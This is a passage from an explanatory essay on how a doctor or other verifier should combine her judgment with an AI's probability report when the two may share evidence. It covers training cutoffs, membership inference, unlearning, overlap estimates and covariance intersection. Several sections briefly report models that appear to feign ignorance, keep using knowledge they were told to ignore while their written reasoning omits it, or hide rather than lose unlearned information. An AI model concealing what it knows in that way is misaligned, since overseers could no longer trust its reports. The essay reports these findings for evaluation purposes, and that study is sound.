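| Headlines dated to the right year | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Headlines dated to the exact day | 47.0% | 7.9% |

A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide, because it is meant to warn users about outdated answers. When Paleka and colleagues told one model that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that officials had announced only on 8 November. They conclude that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. The model's release date is a safer limit, unless the company later adds news to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

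The doctor should also note the exact model version and the date she used it, because one model name can refer to several internal versions, as Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing Shadows*. She must turn off any search tool.

The date to compare with the cutoff is when the information first became public, which may be earlier than the date on the document. A journal might publish the trial in June, months after the researchers presented the result at a conference and the manufacturer's share price jumped.

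Asking only about future events does not rule out overlap. Some forecasting benchmarks use only questions that are still open when the model answers, which *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes as a way to avoid contamination from training. This ensures that the model has not learned the outcome, but it may still have learned the verifier's evidence. For example, an AI that forecasts whether a regulator will approve the drug next year may well have learned about the trial.

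The date test can show that a model didn't learn the evidence in training, but not that it did. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for share prices from before its training cutoff, its average error was 11% for the largest companies and 25% for the smallest. Much less has been written about small companies, and a model may likewise have learned little about an obscure trial reported before its cutoff.

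### Comparing an earlier version with a later one

If the developer still offers a version of the model from before the trial, the doctor can ask both versions about the drug. Suppose the earlier version reports 13% and the later one 67%, so the odds rose by a factor of about 13.5. Some of that rise may be because the later version reasons better or is more optimistic about new drugs in general. She can estimate how much by asking both versions about similar drugs for which no new results appeared. If the odds for those drugs rose by a factor of 1.5 on average, dividing 13.5 by 1.5 leaves 9, the trial's likelihood ratio.

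This works only if nothing else about the drug appeared between the two versions. If the laboratory study came out in the same period, the comparison would give a factor of 18 instead of 9. The doctor would then remove both the study and the trial from the AI's report, and stay at 50% when the right answer is 67%.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with forecasting questions that were settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached the end of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21, so general ability can't explain its lead on the earlier questions.

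A cleaner comparison uses models that differ only in the dates of their training data. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such models, trained from scratch with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Modern versions of the question-and-answer examples that teach a model to follow instructions could also reveal later events, so the researchers limited each example to material from a document of the right period, plus common connecting words.

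One study used language models to rate whether each of about 61,000 news headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. Each headline got one rating from a model trained only on data from before the headline's year, and another from the latest model, whose training data could include what happened next. The study then split the latest model's rating into the earlier model's rating and the difference between the two. If hindsight had added nothing, the difference should not have predicted the next day's return, but an increase of one standard deviation in the difference went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher. The models' average scores on general language tests rose only from 39.4 to 41.8 between the 2013 and 2024 versions, so better language skills probably explain little of this.

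Economists call this kind of hindsight "lookahead bias". Its size varies between models and tasks. Yan and colleagues did not find it in ChronoGPT, another family of dated models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a modest bias in predicting returns from news.

Dated models are also small. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, and a larger model may retain much more from the same document. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing a dated model with an ordinary one of similar size, and treats the result as a conservative lower bound on lookahead bias. The doctor could use such models to check whether evidence like the trial changes a model's answer, but not to measure how much the trial moved her own AI's estimate of 67%.

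### Can the model recall the source?

The doctor can also open a new session and ask the AI about the trial without supplying the paper. She might ask how many patients took part and what the main result was, or give the first sentence of the abstract and ask for the next. If the AI states unusual figures correctly, it has almost certainly learned them. Rounder or more predictable figures might be guesses, so she should also ask about similar trials published after the model's release and see how often it gets their figures right.

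Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall by giving Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure is the probability that the model assigns to "up" and "down" together. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%, although the question did not mention the loan. On average, the measure was well above zero for dates covered by the training data and fell almost to zero after the cutoff in December 2023.

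An AI may have learned about the trial even if it can't recall it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe every recall test as a lower bound on what a model remembers, because a different question might bring out more. GPT-4o correctly recalled whether Apple's share price had risen or fallen over a month 73% of the time, and 84% of the time when the question included the closing prices of the previous two months. The extra prices alone probably don't explain the improvement, because with the same help the model was right only 56% of the time for months after its training cutoff, though that figure is based on only about ten months.

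A model can also learn a conclusion without the details. If its training data included a news story saying that the drug succeeded in a large trial, the model might not be able to give any figures from the trial, but its probability could still reflect the full likelihood ratio of 9. So the doctor should ask the model what is known about the drug as well as what the trial found.

### Statistical tests of what was in the training data

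A tester can use membership inference to try to determine whether a model's training data included a particular document, even if the model can't reproduce it. Models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. In the simplest version, the tester therefore calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the document, given the words before it, and classifies the document as training data if the probabilities are high enough. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

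Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a test by its AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The best test had an AUC of only 0.56 on the largest model.

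Duan and colleagues found two main reasons why it was hard to tell whether a model had seen a document. The models had seen a huge amount of text, most of it only about once, so a single document left little trace. Documents from outside the training data also often resembled those inside it. In Wikipedia articles that the models had not seen, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests had seemed to work better because they compared older documents with newer ones, which differ in content and wording whether or not a model has seen them.

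More powerful tests use reference models. Researchers train many models on random halves of a collection, so that some have seen a given document and others have not. They then compare how well the target model predicts that document with how well each group does, to see which group it is closer to. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models for this purpose, with up to a billion parameters each. For target models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70.

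An AUC of 0.70 would not help the doctor much. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included the trial. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the test has equal false positive and false negative rates, a positive result raises this to only about 64%. With an AUC of 0.56, it would be 54%.

Later work has not made the test reliable for single documents. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines the method that Hayes and colleagues used. In well-regularized models, with realistic assumptions about how many documents were in the training data, the share of positive results that were correct fell far below its earlier level of nearly 100%. The scores were still useful for ranking documents by how likely they were to have been in the training data. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on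 Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), recent tests combine the weak signals from many documents to judge whether a whole dataset was in the training data. Such tests could help a statistician about to analyse a large dataset, but not a doctor who has read one trial.

These tests also detect particular wording, but the doctor needs to know whether the model has already learned the information. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in documents from the training data, the tests confidently classified them as documents the model had not seen. A membership test on the journal article could likewise come back negative even if the model had learned about the trial from a press release.

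### Searching the training data

If the developers have published the training data, the doctor can search it. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) chose the programming model StarCoder partly because its training data are public, and searched the data for problems from 83 software benchmarks. A program compared 1.7 trillion pairs of texts and flagged 6,643 pairs as possible duplicates. Eight people with programming experience then checked those pairs by hand.

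On average, the training data contained 4.8% of the problems in the Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++. But the rates varied greatly between benchmarks, and the training data contained every problem in one of them, QuixBugs. A source's reputation or typical rate of exposure is therefore a poor substitute for searching the training data for the item itself.

A match is much stronger evidence of exposure than a positive result from a membership test. A failed search is less conclusive, because the program flagged only texts with many of the same word pairs. It could miss a newspaper's summary of the trial, or a later review that included the trial in its conclusions. The doctor should search for the drug's name and the trial's main finding as well as the article's wording. For most commercial models she can't search, because the developers don't publish the training data.

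### Telling the model to disregard what it learned

Simply telling the AI to answer as if the trial had never taken place may not work. Researchers have tested such instructions mainly by giving models an artificial cutoff date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes tests on three models, including GPT-4o. The instruction worked on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly for a later fact, but on only 19.2% of questions where the later event mattered indirectly. In one indirect example, a model with an artificial cutoff in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had not begun. The doctor's question is also indirect, since she asks about the drug and not about the trial.

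Better instructions reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that had models restate their artificial cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, then answer. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff.

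In economic forecasting, the effect of telling a model to ignore later knowledge can depend on where the instruction appears. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o about US economic growth and told it to use nothing it knew from after 2010. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model was right in 98% of the cases after 2010, as accurate as it was for earlier years. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, it declined to answer 38 of 51 questions and got 69% of the other 13 right. The second result looks more like ignorance, but a model that knew the answers but acted as if it didn't could produce the same pattern.

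In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found a way to detect when a model uses knowledge it was told to ignore. They gave models real figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, told them to use no knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or later, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the forecast date to 2030. A model that used only the figures and older knowledge should give the same range of forecasts both times. They ran this test on three models for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, and none of the models passed. A model might also fail because the year itself affects its answers, so they compared forecasts for different future years and found mostly smaller differences than between the real dates and 2030.

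Li and colleagues tested an artificial cutoff on nine models, using 477 event forecasting questions. Without any instruction, the models did far better on questions settled before their actual cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. Human forecasters had found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty can't explain the rest of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the models had read so much about events such as elections.

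The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations did not mention anything after the artificial cutoff, yet these models had larger remaining gaps than the others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* instead found that reasoning models followed the instruction better on indirect questions. But it counted a success whenever the model switched to the other answer, while Li and colleagues checked whether the probabilities were still suspiciously accurate. Li and colleagues' measure is more relevant to double counting, because a report can change and still reflect part of the evidence.

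Suppose the instruction removes half of the trial's weight, a factor of 3 in the odds, from the AI's report. The AI then reports 40% instead of the 18% it would give if it had never learned of the trial. If the doctor treats the 40% as independent of her evidence, she reaches 86%, which is better than 95% but still far above the correct 67%.

### From exposure to influence

Finding the trial in the training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but the doctor needs to know how much the trial changed the AI's report. The model may have learned almost nothing from the trial, or may have learned its result without using it in this answer.

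Gao and colleagues tested whether recall influenced a model's forecasts by checking whether the forecasts were more accurate where recall was stronger. When Llama-3.3-70B rated a headline one step more favourably, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. For companies and dates where the recall measure was one standard deviation higher, the same step predicted a further 0.067 points, about a third more. This extra accuracy disappeared after the model's training cutoff, as expected if it came from recall. The method needs thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and it measures an average effect, so it can't show how much of one 67% report came from one trial.

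Zhou and colleagues found that, on one set of programming problems, a version of StarCoder had a success rate 4.9 times as high on problems in its training data as on the others, but those problems might also have been easier. Evertz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by controlling the exposure themselves. When they added 20% of the test data to the material used for a model's final training, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount they added. But an effect on test scores can't be converted into the weight of one piece of evidence in a probability.

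Training-data attribution tries to measure that quantity. It estimates how a particular answer would change if the developers had trained the model without a given document. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the document and ask again, but this takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations. With enough reference models like those Hayes and colleagues trained, the doctor could use the direct method by comparing the average log-odds for her claim between models whose training data included the trial and models whose training data did not.

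Attribution has the same weakness as deleting passages from a prompt one at a time. If a hundred web pages report the trial, removing any one may change nothing, so each will seem to have no influence. To measure the trial's influence, the developers would have to remove every page that reports or reflects its result. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text from a model and how well the membership test worked on it. Signs of memorization can therefore disagree, and neither extraction nor the membership test measures how much a text influenced a probability.

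Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. If it worked perfectly, the doctor could ask the original model and the altered one about the drug, and the difference in log-odds between their answers would be the trial's weight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that an outsider who sees only the answers can't tell whether a model has lost the information or has learned not to reveal it. This wouldn't matter to the doctor if the altered model reported the same 18% as a model that had never seen the trial, but it would matter if the altered model stopped mentioning the trial and still reported 40%. Developers should therefore test whether unlearning changes the probabilities a model reports. For example, they could train a small model with the trial, make it unlearn the trial, and compare its reports with those of an identical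 model trained without it.

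## Can past cases show how much a report overlaps with the verifier's evidence?

Suppose the doctor has used the AI for years but can't inspect its prompt or training data. If she wrote down her own probability for each patient before seeing the AI's report, and later learned who had the disease, she can still estimate the overlap from these records.

### Fitting the outcome to both probabilities

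She first subtracts the prior log-odds from her own log-odds and from the AI's. This leaves the weight of the evidence that each had, x for her and y for the AI. She then uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to fit the formula

log-odds of the disease = a + bx + cy

The fit finds the values of a, b and c that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The constant a stands for the prior, and b and c are the weights she should have given to her own evidence and the AI's.

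Naive combination assumes that b and c are both 1. Under the cue-pool model described earlier, both weights should be 1/(1 + λ) if the verifier and the AI are equally capable, so weights of 0.8 would imply an overlap share λ of 0.25. If b is close to 0 and c is close to 1, the AI probably has all her evidence and she should adopt its report.

A weight below 1 can also result from overconfidence. If the AI's log-odds are always twice what its evidence justifies, c will be 0.5 even without any overlap. The doctor can check for this by fitting the outcome to each set of log-odds separately. Calibrated log-odds get a weight of 1 when fitted alone, so if their weight falls when the other set is added, the cause is dependence between the two sets.

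Forensic scientists use the same method to merge evidence. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) combines scores from different systems for judging whether two texts have the same author, with weights fitted to pairs whose authorship is known. *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020) combines people's judgments about voices with a machine's, on the reasoning that the combination should beat either alone if people and machines use different strategies. The researchers had so little data that they calibrated and evaluated the scores on the same judgments, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

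### Why agreement alone is not enough

Counting how often the verifier and the AI agree doesn't by itself show how much evidence they share, because two accurate sources agree often even if they share none. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so on yes-or-no questions they agree 82% of the time. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the result by its maximum possible value. If the two sources agreed in 91% of cases, the corrected figure would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

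Log-odds need a similar correction. Two parties with a capability of 4 are each right 92% of the time. Even if they share no evidence, their log-odds have a correlation of 0.67 across all claims, because both are usually high for true claims and low for false ones. Two parties with a capability of 1 who share half their evidence have the same correlation.

The difference appears when the verifier looks at true and false claims separately. Among true claims, the correlation is 0 for the parties who share nothing and 0.5 for those who share half. Once the truth is fixed, accuracy no longer makes the two sets of log-odds correlate, so in the model only shared evidence can. Dividing their covariance within each group by the variance of the AI's log-odds gives a direct estimate of λ.

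### The ChatBench estimates

Kong and colleagues applied these ideas to a dataset of conversations between people and AIs, collected for *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). That study gave online workers multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and randomly assigned each worker to OpenAI's GPT-4o or a smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. In the part that Kong and colleagues used, workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then consulted the AI and answered again.

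Kong and colleagues matched each worker's first and second answers to the same question and kept the cases where the AI had recommended a definite answer. This left 2,199 paired observations from 315 workers on 389 questions. Of these observations, 1,160 involved GPT-4o and 1,039 involved Llama.

The workers and the AIs had not stated probabilities, so Kong and colleagues calculated the log-odds from how often each was right. For the AI, they used its success rate in up to 50 attempts at the same question. An AI that was right in 45 of 50 attempts would get a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In 62% of the observations, the AI was always right or always wrong, which would make the log-odds infinite, so they replaced 100% with 99.5% and 0% with 0.5%.

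There were two measures for the workers. The first was stated confidence, converted into the success rate of workers who reported the same confidence level: 79% for "very confident", 57% for "somewhat confident" and 29% for "not confident". The second was the share of workers who got the question right without help.

They used this second measure to estimate λ directly, from the covariance left after separating right answers from wrong ones. The overlap was 0.071 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.041 to 0.100) and 0.127 for Llama (0.100 to 0.154). It varied much more between subjects.

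| Subject | Observations | λ, GPT-4o | λ, Llama-3.1-8b | λ, both AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,388 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Physics | 497 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 314 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kong and colleagues suggest that people and AIs rely on the same procedures in mathematics but reach moral judgments in more individual ways. They also suggest that a small model depends more on cues that people have too.

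λ is the shared fraction of the AI's evidence, so even when λ is low, the shared part can still be a large fraction of the worker's own evidence. Kong and colleagues put the workers' capability at about 0.4 and GPT-4o's at about 2. With λ at 7%, the shared part is about 0.14, more than a third of what the workers had. This figure is rough because the capabilities come from the confidence measure and λ does not.

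Another method gave overlaps of 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama, several times as high as before and in the opposite order. Kong and colleagues fitted the correctness of the workers' final answers to the two sets of log-odds, this time using stated confidence, and calculated what overlap and behaviour would produce the fitted weights. They prefer the lower figures, which don't depend on a theory of how workers behave. But the lower figures reflect how workers in general did on a question, not what one worker knew. A question that is hard for both people and AIs would raise the covariance even if they had no evidence in common. Kong and colleagues don't present the figures as precise, and the safest conclusion is that overlap differs between subjects.

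The two methods give more similar estimates of how much workers trusted the AI. Workers gave its evidence 0.285 of the Bayesian weight by one method and 0.254 by the other. Their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, but those who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker ended up following it in 70% of cases. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because it could not judge the AI's explanation as the workers could.

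It is hard to tell from the data whether workers allowed for the overlap. Kong and colleagues measure awareness on a scale from 0, for a worker who neglects the overlap completely, to 1, for a worker who allows for it fully. One method gave 0.315 and the other gave 1. The overlaps were only 0.071 and 0.127, so a fully aware worker would give GPT-4o's log-odds about 2% more weight than Llama's. A worker who neglected the overlap completely would weight them equally, and noise could easily hide so small a difference.

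Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect. When they forced awareness to be 0, the formula fitted the workers' behaviour with 141 times the squared error. However, this also forces the weight on the workers' own evidence to be exactly 1, so workers who discounted their own confidence for some other reason would produce a similar misfit. A separate test rejected complete neglect only narrowly, with a result that chance alone would produce almost 5% of the time. These results are weak evidence compared with the Danish survey, in which physicians ignored an overlap that the researchers had pointed out to them.

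### Does each party add anything to the other?

The doctor may not need a value for λ. Past cases can also show whether her judgment and the AI's report each contain information that the other lacks.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether an expert uses information that an algorithm lacks. It has four steps:

1. Find pairs of past cases in which the algorithm's inputs were identical.
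2. Count the errors in the expert's predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times.

If the expert relied only on the algorithm's inputs, the swaps should make no difference on average, because the inputs don't distinguish the two cases. If the original predictions contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the expert must have used information beyond those inputs.

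Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or be back in hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the patients who needed admission. The physicians missed about 1%.

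The physicians still had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. For example, a physician can ask about blood thinners, which the score leaves out. So a verifier who is less accurate than an AI may still have private evidence that would improve the AI's report.

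The test also works if the doctor pairs patients for whom the AI reported the same probability, rather than patients with the same AI inputs, and swaps her own probabilities within each pair. If the swaps made no difference to her errors, she would have a good reason to adopt the AI's reports. If they increased her errors, she might have private evidence, or she might weigh the shared evidence better than the AI does. Pairing patients by the AI's inputs would rule out the second explanation.

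To find out whether the AI adds anything to her judgment, she can reverse the test by pairing patients to whom she gave the same probability and swapping the AI's reports. In the original case, she gives 50% to every patient with a positive test. The AI reports 67% if the old records contain the note and 36% if they don't, so swapping its reports would make them less accurate, which would show that it has evidence she lacks. Swapping her probabilities among patients for whom the AI reports 67% would change nothing, because they all tested positive and she gave each of them 50%.

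These tests detect private and new evidence, but they don't measure shared evidence. Two parties can each have something to add whether they share half their evidence or none. The weights in a weighted average don't measure shared evidence either. Alur, Stadie and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with market prices, and found that the system added something to the price on the harder prediction-market questions. The 95% interval for its weight on those questions was 0.12 to 0.47. But they required the two weights to sum to 1, so two equally good forecasts would each get half the weight, whether they shared almost all their evidence or none.

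Predictions can also change outcomes. If a physician admits a patient and early treatment prevents a crisis, the records may show a false alarm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which applies this kind of test to college advisers, warns that another factor may connect an adviser's actions with a student's results. It recommends looking for direct evidence that advisers use information the algorithm lacks.

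### Averages, shared mistakes and new models

An estimate from past cases is an average, and the overlap in one case may be very different. Suppose the AI has all the doctor's evidence for half of her patients and none of it for the other half. If she uses an average λ of 0.5, she will combine two reports of 80% into 86%, when the right answer is 80% for the first half and 94% for the second.

Sorting past cases into groups can help. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected collapsed lungs in 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in the 29.6% of X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who did not have one. A hospital could identify this group in advance from the algorithms'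 agreement and give the radiologists' judgments more weight in it. It could not group cases by differences missing from its records, such as whether someone had typed a patient's remark into the file.

Shared mistakes also look like shared evidence, because both make the two sets of log-odds move together among cases with the same true answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that people and language models make similar errors in everyday reasoning. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of one small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as closely as people's answers matched each other. The fitted weights are still useful when mistakes are shared, but the doctor can't conclude from them that the AI had seen her test.

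The estimates also go out of date. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b both appeared in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. A new model may have different training data, and a search tool may give it the news that the verifier reads. It may also make different mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that stronger models' wrong answers are more often the ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make the same errors as each other, which is another reason to repeat the estimate if the verifier is itself a language model.

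Repeating the overlap estimate takes many cases. If the doctor and the AI are equally capable and the true overlap is 0.5, the direct method would estimate it at between about 0.33 and 0.67 with 100 past cases, and between about 0.45 and 0.55 with 1,000. A busy clinic may collect that many before the next model arrives, but an art dealer probably won't. Even with a long record of earlier paintings, he could not tell whether the AI has read the certificate for the one he is about to buy.

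## What can a verifier do when the overlap is unknown?

Sometimes the doctor can't run any of these checks because hospital software assembles the prompt out of her sight, the developer doesn't publish the training data, and the model is too new to have a record of past cases. She still has to decide what to do with the model's report.

Suppose half of the patients referred to her clinic have the disease. She has two findings, each twice as probable in ill patients as in healthy ones, which together raise the odds of disease from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also reports 80%, and she doesn't know whether it used either finding. If it used neither, naive combination correctly gives 94%. If it used both, the correct answer is 80%. A rule that takes only the two figures can't be right in both cases.

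### Setting limits

Multiplying the two odds gives 16. The correct odds are 16 divided by the odds that the shared evidence alone would justify. They are 16 (a probability of 94%) if the AI used neither finding, 8 (89%) if it used one and 4 (80%) if it used both.

The doctor can set these limits without knowing anything about the AI's other evidence. Any evidence she shares with the AI is among her own findings, so if all her findings favour the disease, the shared part supports the diagnosis no more than all her findings together do, and at the least adds no support. The right answer therefore lies between the AI's report and the naive result. If she also knows that the AI's new evidence favours the disease, the right answer can't be below her own figure either, so the lower limit becomes her figure or the AI's, whichever is higher. For example, if she is at 80% and the AI reports 60%, the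 range is 60% to 86% without this extra knowledge and 80% to 86% with it.

These limits fail if her findings point in different directions. Suppose she reached 80% from a test with a likelihood ratio of 8 and an examination with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If the AI used only the test, the correct odds are 16/8 = 2, or 67%. If it used only the examination, they are 16/(1/2) = 32, or 97%. Both are outside the 80% to 94% range. The art dealer's two reports of 73% could support only 27% for the same reason.

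She can still calculate a wider range. She divides 16 by the combined likelihood ratio of all her favourable findings to get the lower limit, and by the combined likelihood ratio of all her unfavourable findings to get the upper limit. As probabilities, the limits here are 67% and 97%. This assumes the AI gives her findings the same weight as she does.

### Guessing the overlap share

The doctor can guess the overlap share if she needs a single figure. In Kong and colleagues' cue-pool model, a verifier as capable as the AI divides the sum of the two log-odds by 1 plus her guess. With a guess of 0.5, two reports of 80% combine to 86%.

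The guess for λ should be the share of the AI's information that the verifier already has, not the share of its items. Amin and colleagues weight each cue by its precision for this reason. Suppose the AI has a scan worth six units of information and four minor findings worth one unit each. A doctor who knows the minor findings but not the scan has four of the AI's five items but only four of its ten units of information, so λ is 0.4.

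If the AI is more capable than the verifier, some guesses about the overlap can't be right. For example, an AI with twice her capability can share at most half of its evidence with her. If she guesses that the shared fraction is 0.75, the formula gives her own log-odds a weight of 4 and the AI's a weight of −2.

The verifier loses accuracy whether she assumes too much overlap or too little. Suppose she and the AI each report 80%. If she answers 94% when the AI had all her evidence, or 80% when it had none, she is off by 14 percentage points, so squared error treats the two mistakes alike. Log loss penalizes the overconfident answer more (0.115 compared with 0.081). The gap widens as the reports become more extreme, and with two reports of 95% the penalties are 0.099 and 0.040.

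The next table gives the average log loss over all claims in the cue-pool model when the verifier and the AI each have a capability of 1. Lower is better.

| True overlap share | Guess of 0 (naive) | Guess of 0.5 | Guess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A doctor with no idea of the overlap does reasonably well by guessing 0.5, which never loses more than about 0.02. A guess of 0 loses 0.08 if the overlap is complete, and a guess of 1 loses 0.05 if there is none.

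Undercounting can be a worse mistake than overcounting. Shao and colleagues calculated the loss from several fixed rules, measured as the squared distance from the correct probability, on their problems with two sources and three reports from each. Counting all six reports gives a loss of 0.030 if the reports from each source are copies. Counting only the earliest from each source gives a loss of 0.045 if the reports' errors are independent. A more accurate way to be cautious is to count each source once, according to the majority of its reports. This gives a loss of at most 0.019, because it also uses the information in the later reports.

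### Averaging the log-odds

Another option is to average the two log-odds with weights that add up to 1:

w × (verifier's log-odds) + (1 − w) × (AI's log-odds)

Combining two identical reports leaves the probability unchanged, so 80% and 80% give 80% for any value of w. With equal weights, this is the same as assuming complete overlap in the formula above.

In the earlier notation, where p is the prior and s, v and n are the shared, private and new evidence, the average equals p + s + wv + (1 − w)n. It counts the prior and the shared evidence exactly once, however much evidence is shared, but gives the private and new evidence too little weight. If all the evidence favours the claim, the average can be too low but never too high.

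The idea comes from covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997 for combining estimates whose errors may be correlated to an unknown degree. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents it as the principled alternative to naive fusion, which makes a robot overconfident. Suppose robot A estimates a position as a with variance P, and robot B estimates it as b with variance Q. Covariance intersection chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates a combined estimate c with variance R:

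1/R = ω/P + (1 − ω)/Q

c = R × (ωa/P + (1 − ω)b/Q)

For a position in two or three dimensions, P, Q and R are covariance matrices, and the reciprocals become matrix inverses. The usual choice of ω makes R as small as possible by some measure, such as the sum of the variances.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates covariance intersection with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because one estimate might be a copy of the other.

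Combining the estimates can still help when each is more precise in a different direction. Suppose robot A's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and robot B's has the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction, for a total of 3.2 instead of the 5 that each robot has alone. Naive fusion would give 0.8 in each direction. A single number, however, has no separate directions to trade off, so R is smallest when all the weight goes to the more precise estimate.

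If neither robot understates its error, the estimate produced by covariance intersection doesn't understate its error either, whatever the correlation, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) proves that covariance intersection is optimal among linear rules with this property. A robot that knows something about the correlation can guarantee a lower variance. For example, if two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is at most 0.5, their average has a variance of at most 0.75. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) develops rules for using such partial knowledge.

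### Why the guarantee is weaker for probabilities

For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as raising each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) reviews this method, which also applies to other distributions and is known as Chernoff fusion or the geometric mean density. For a claim that is either true or false, it gives the weighted average of the log-odds.

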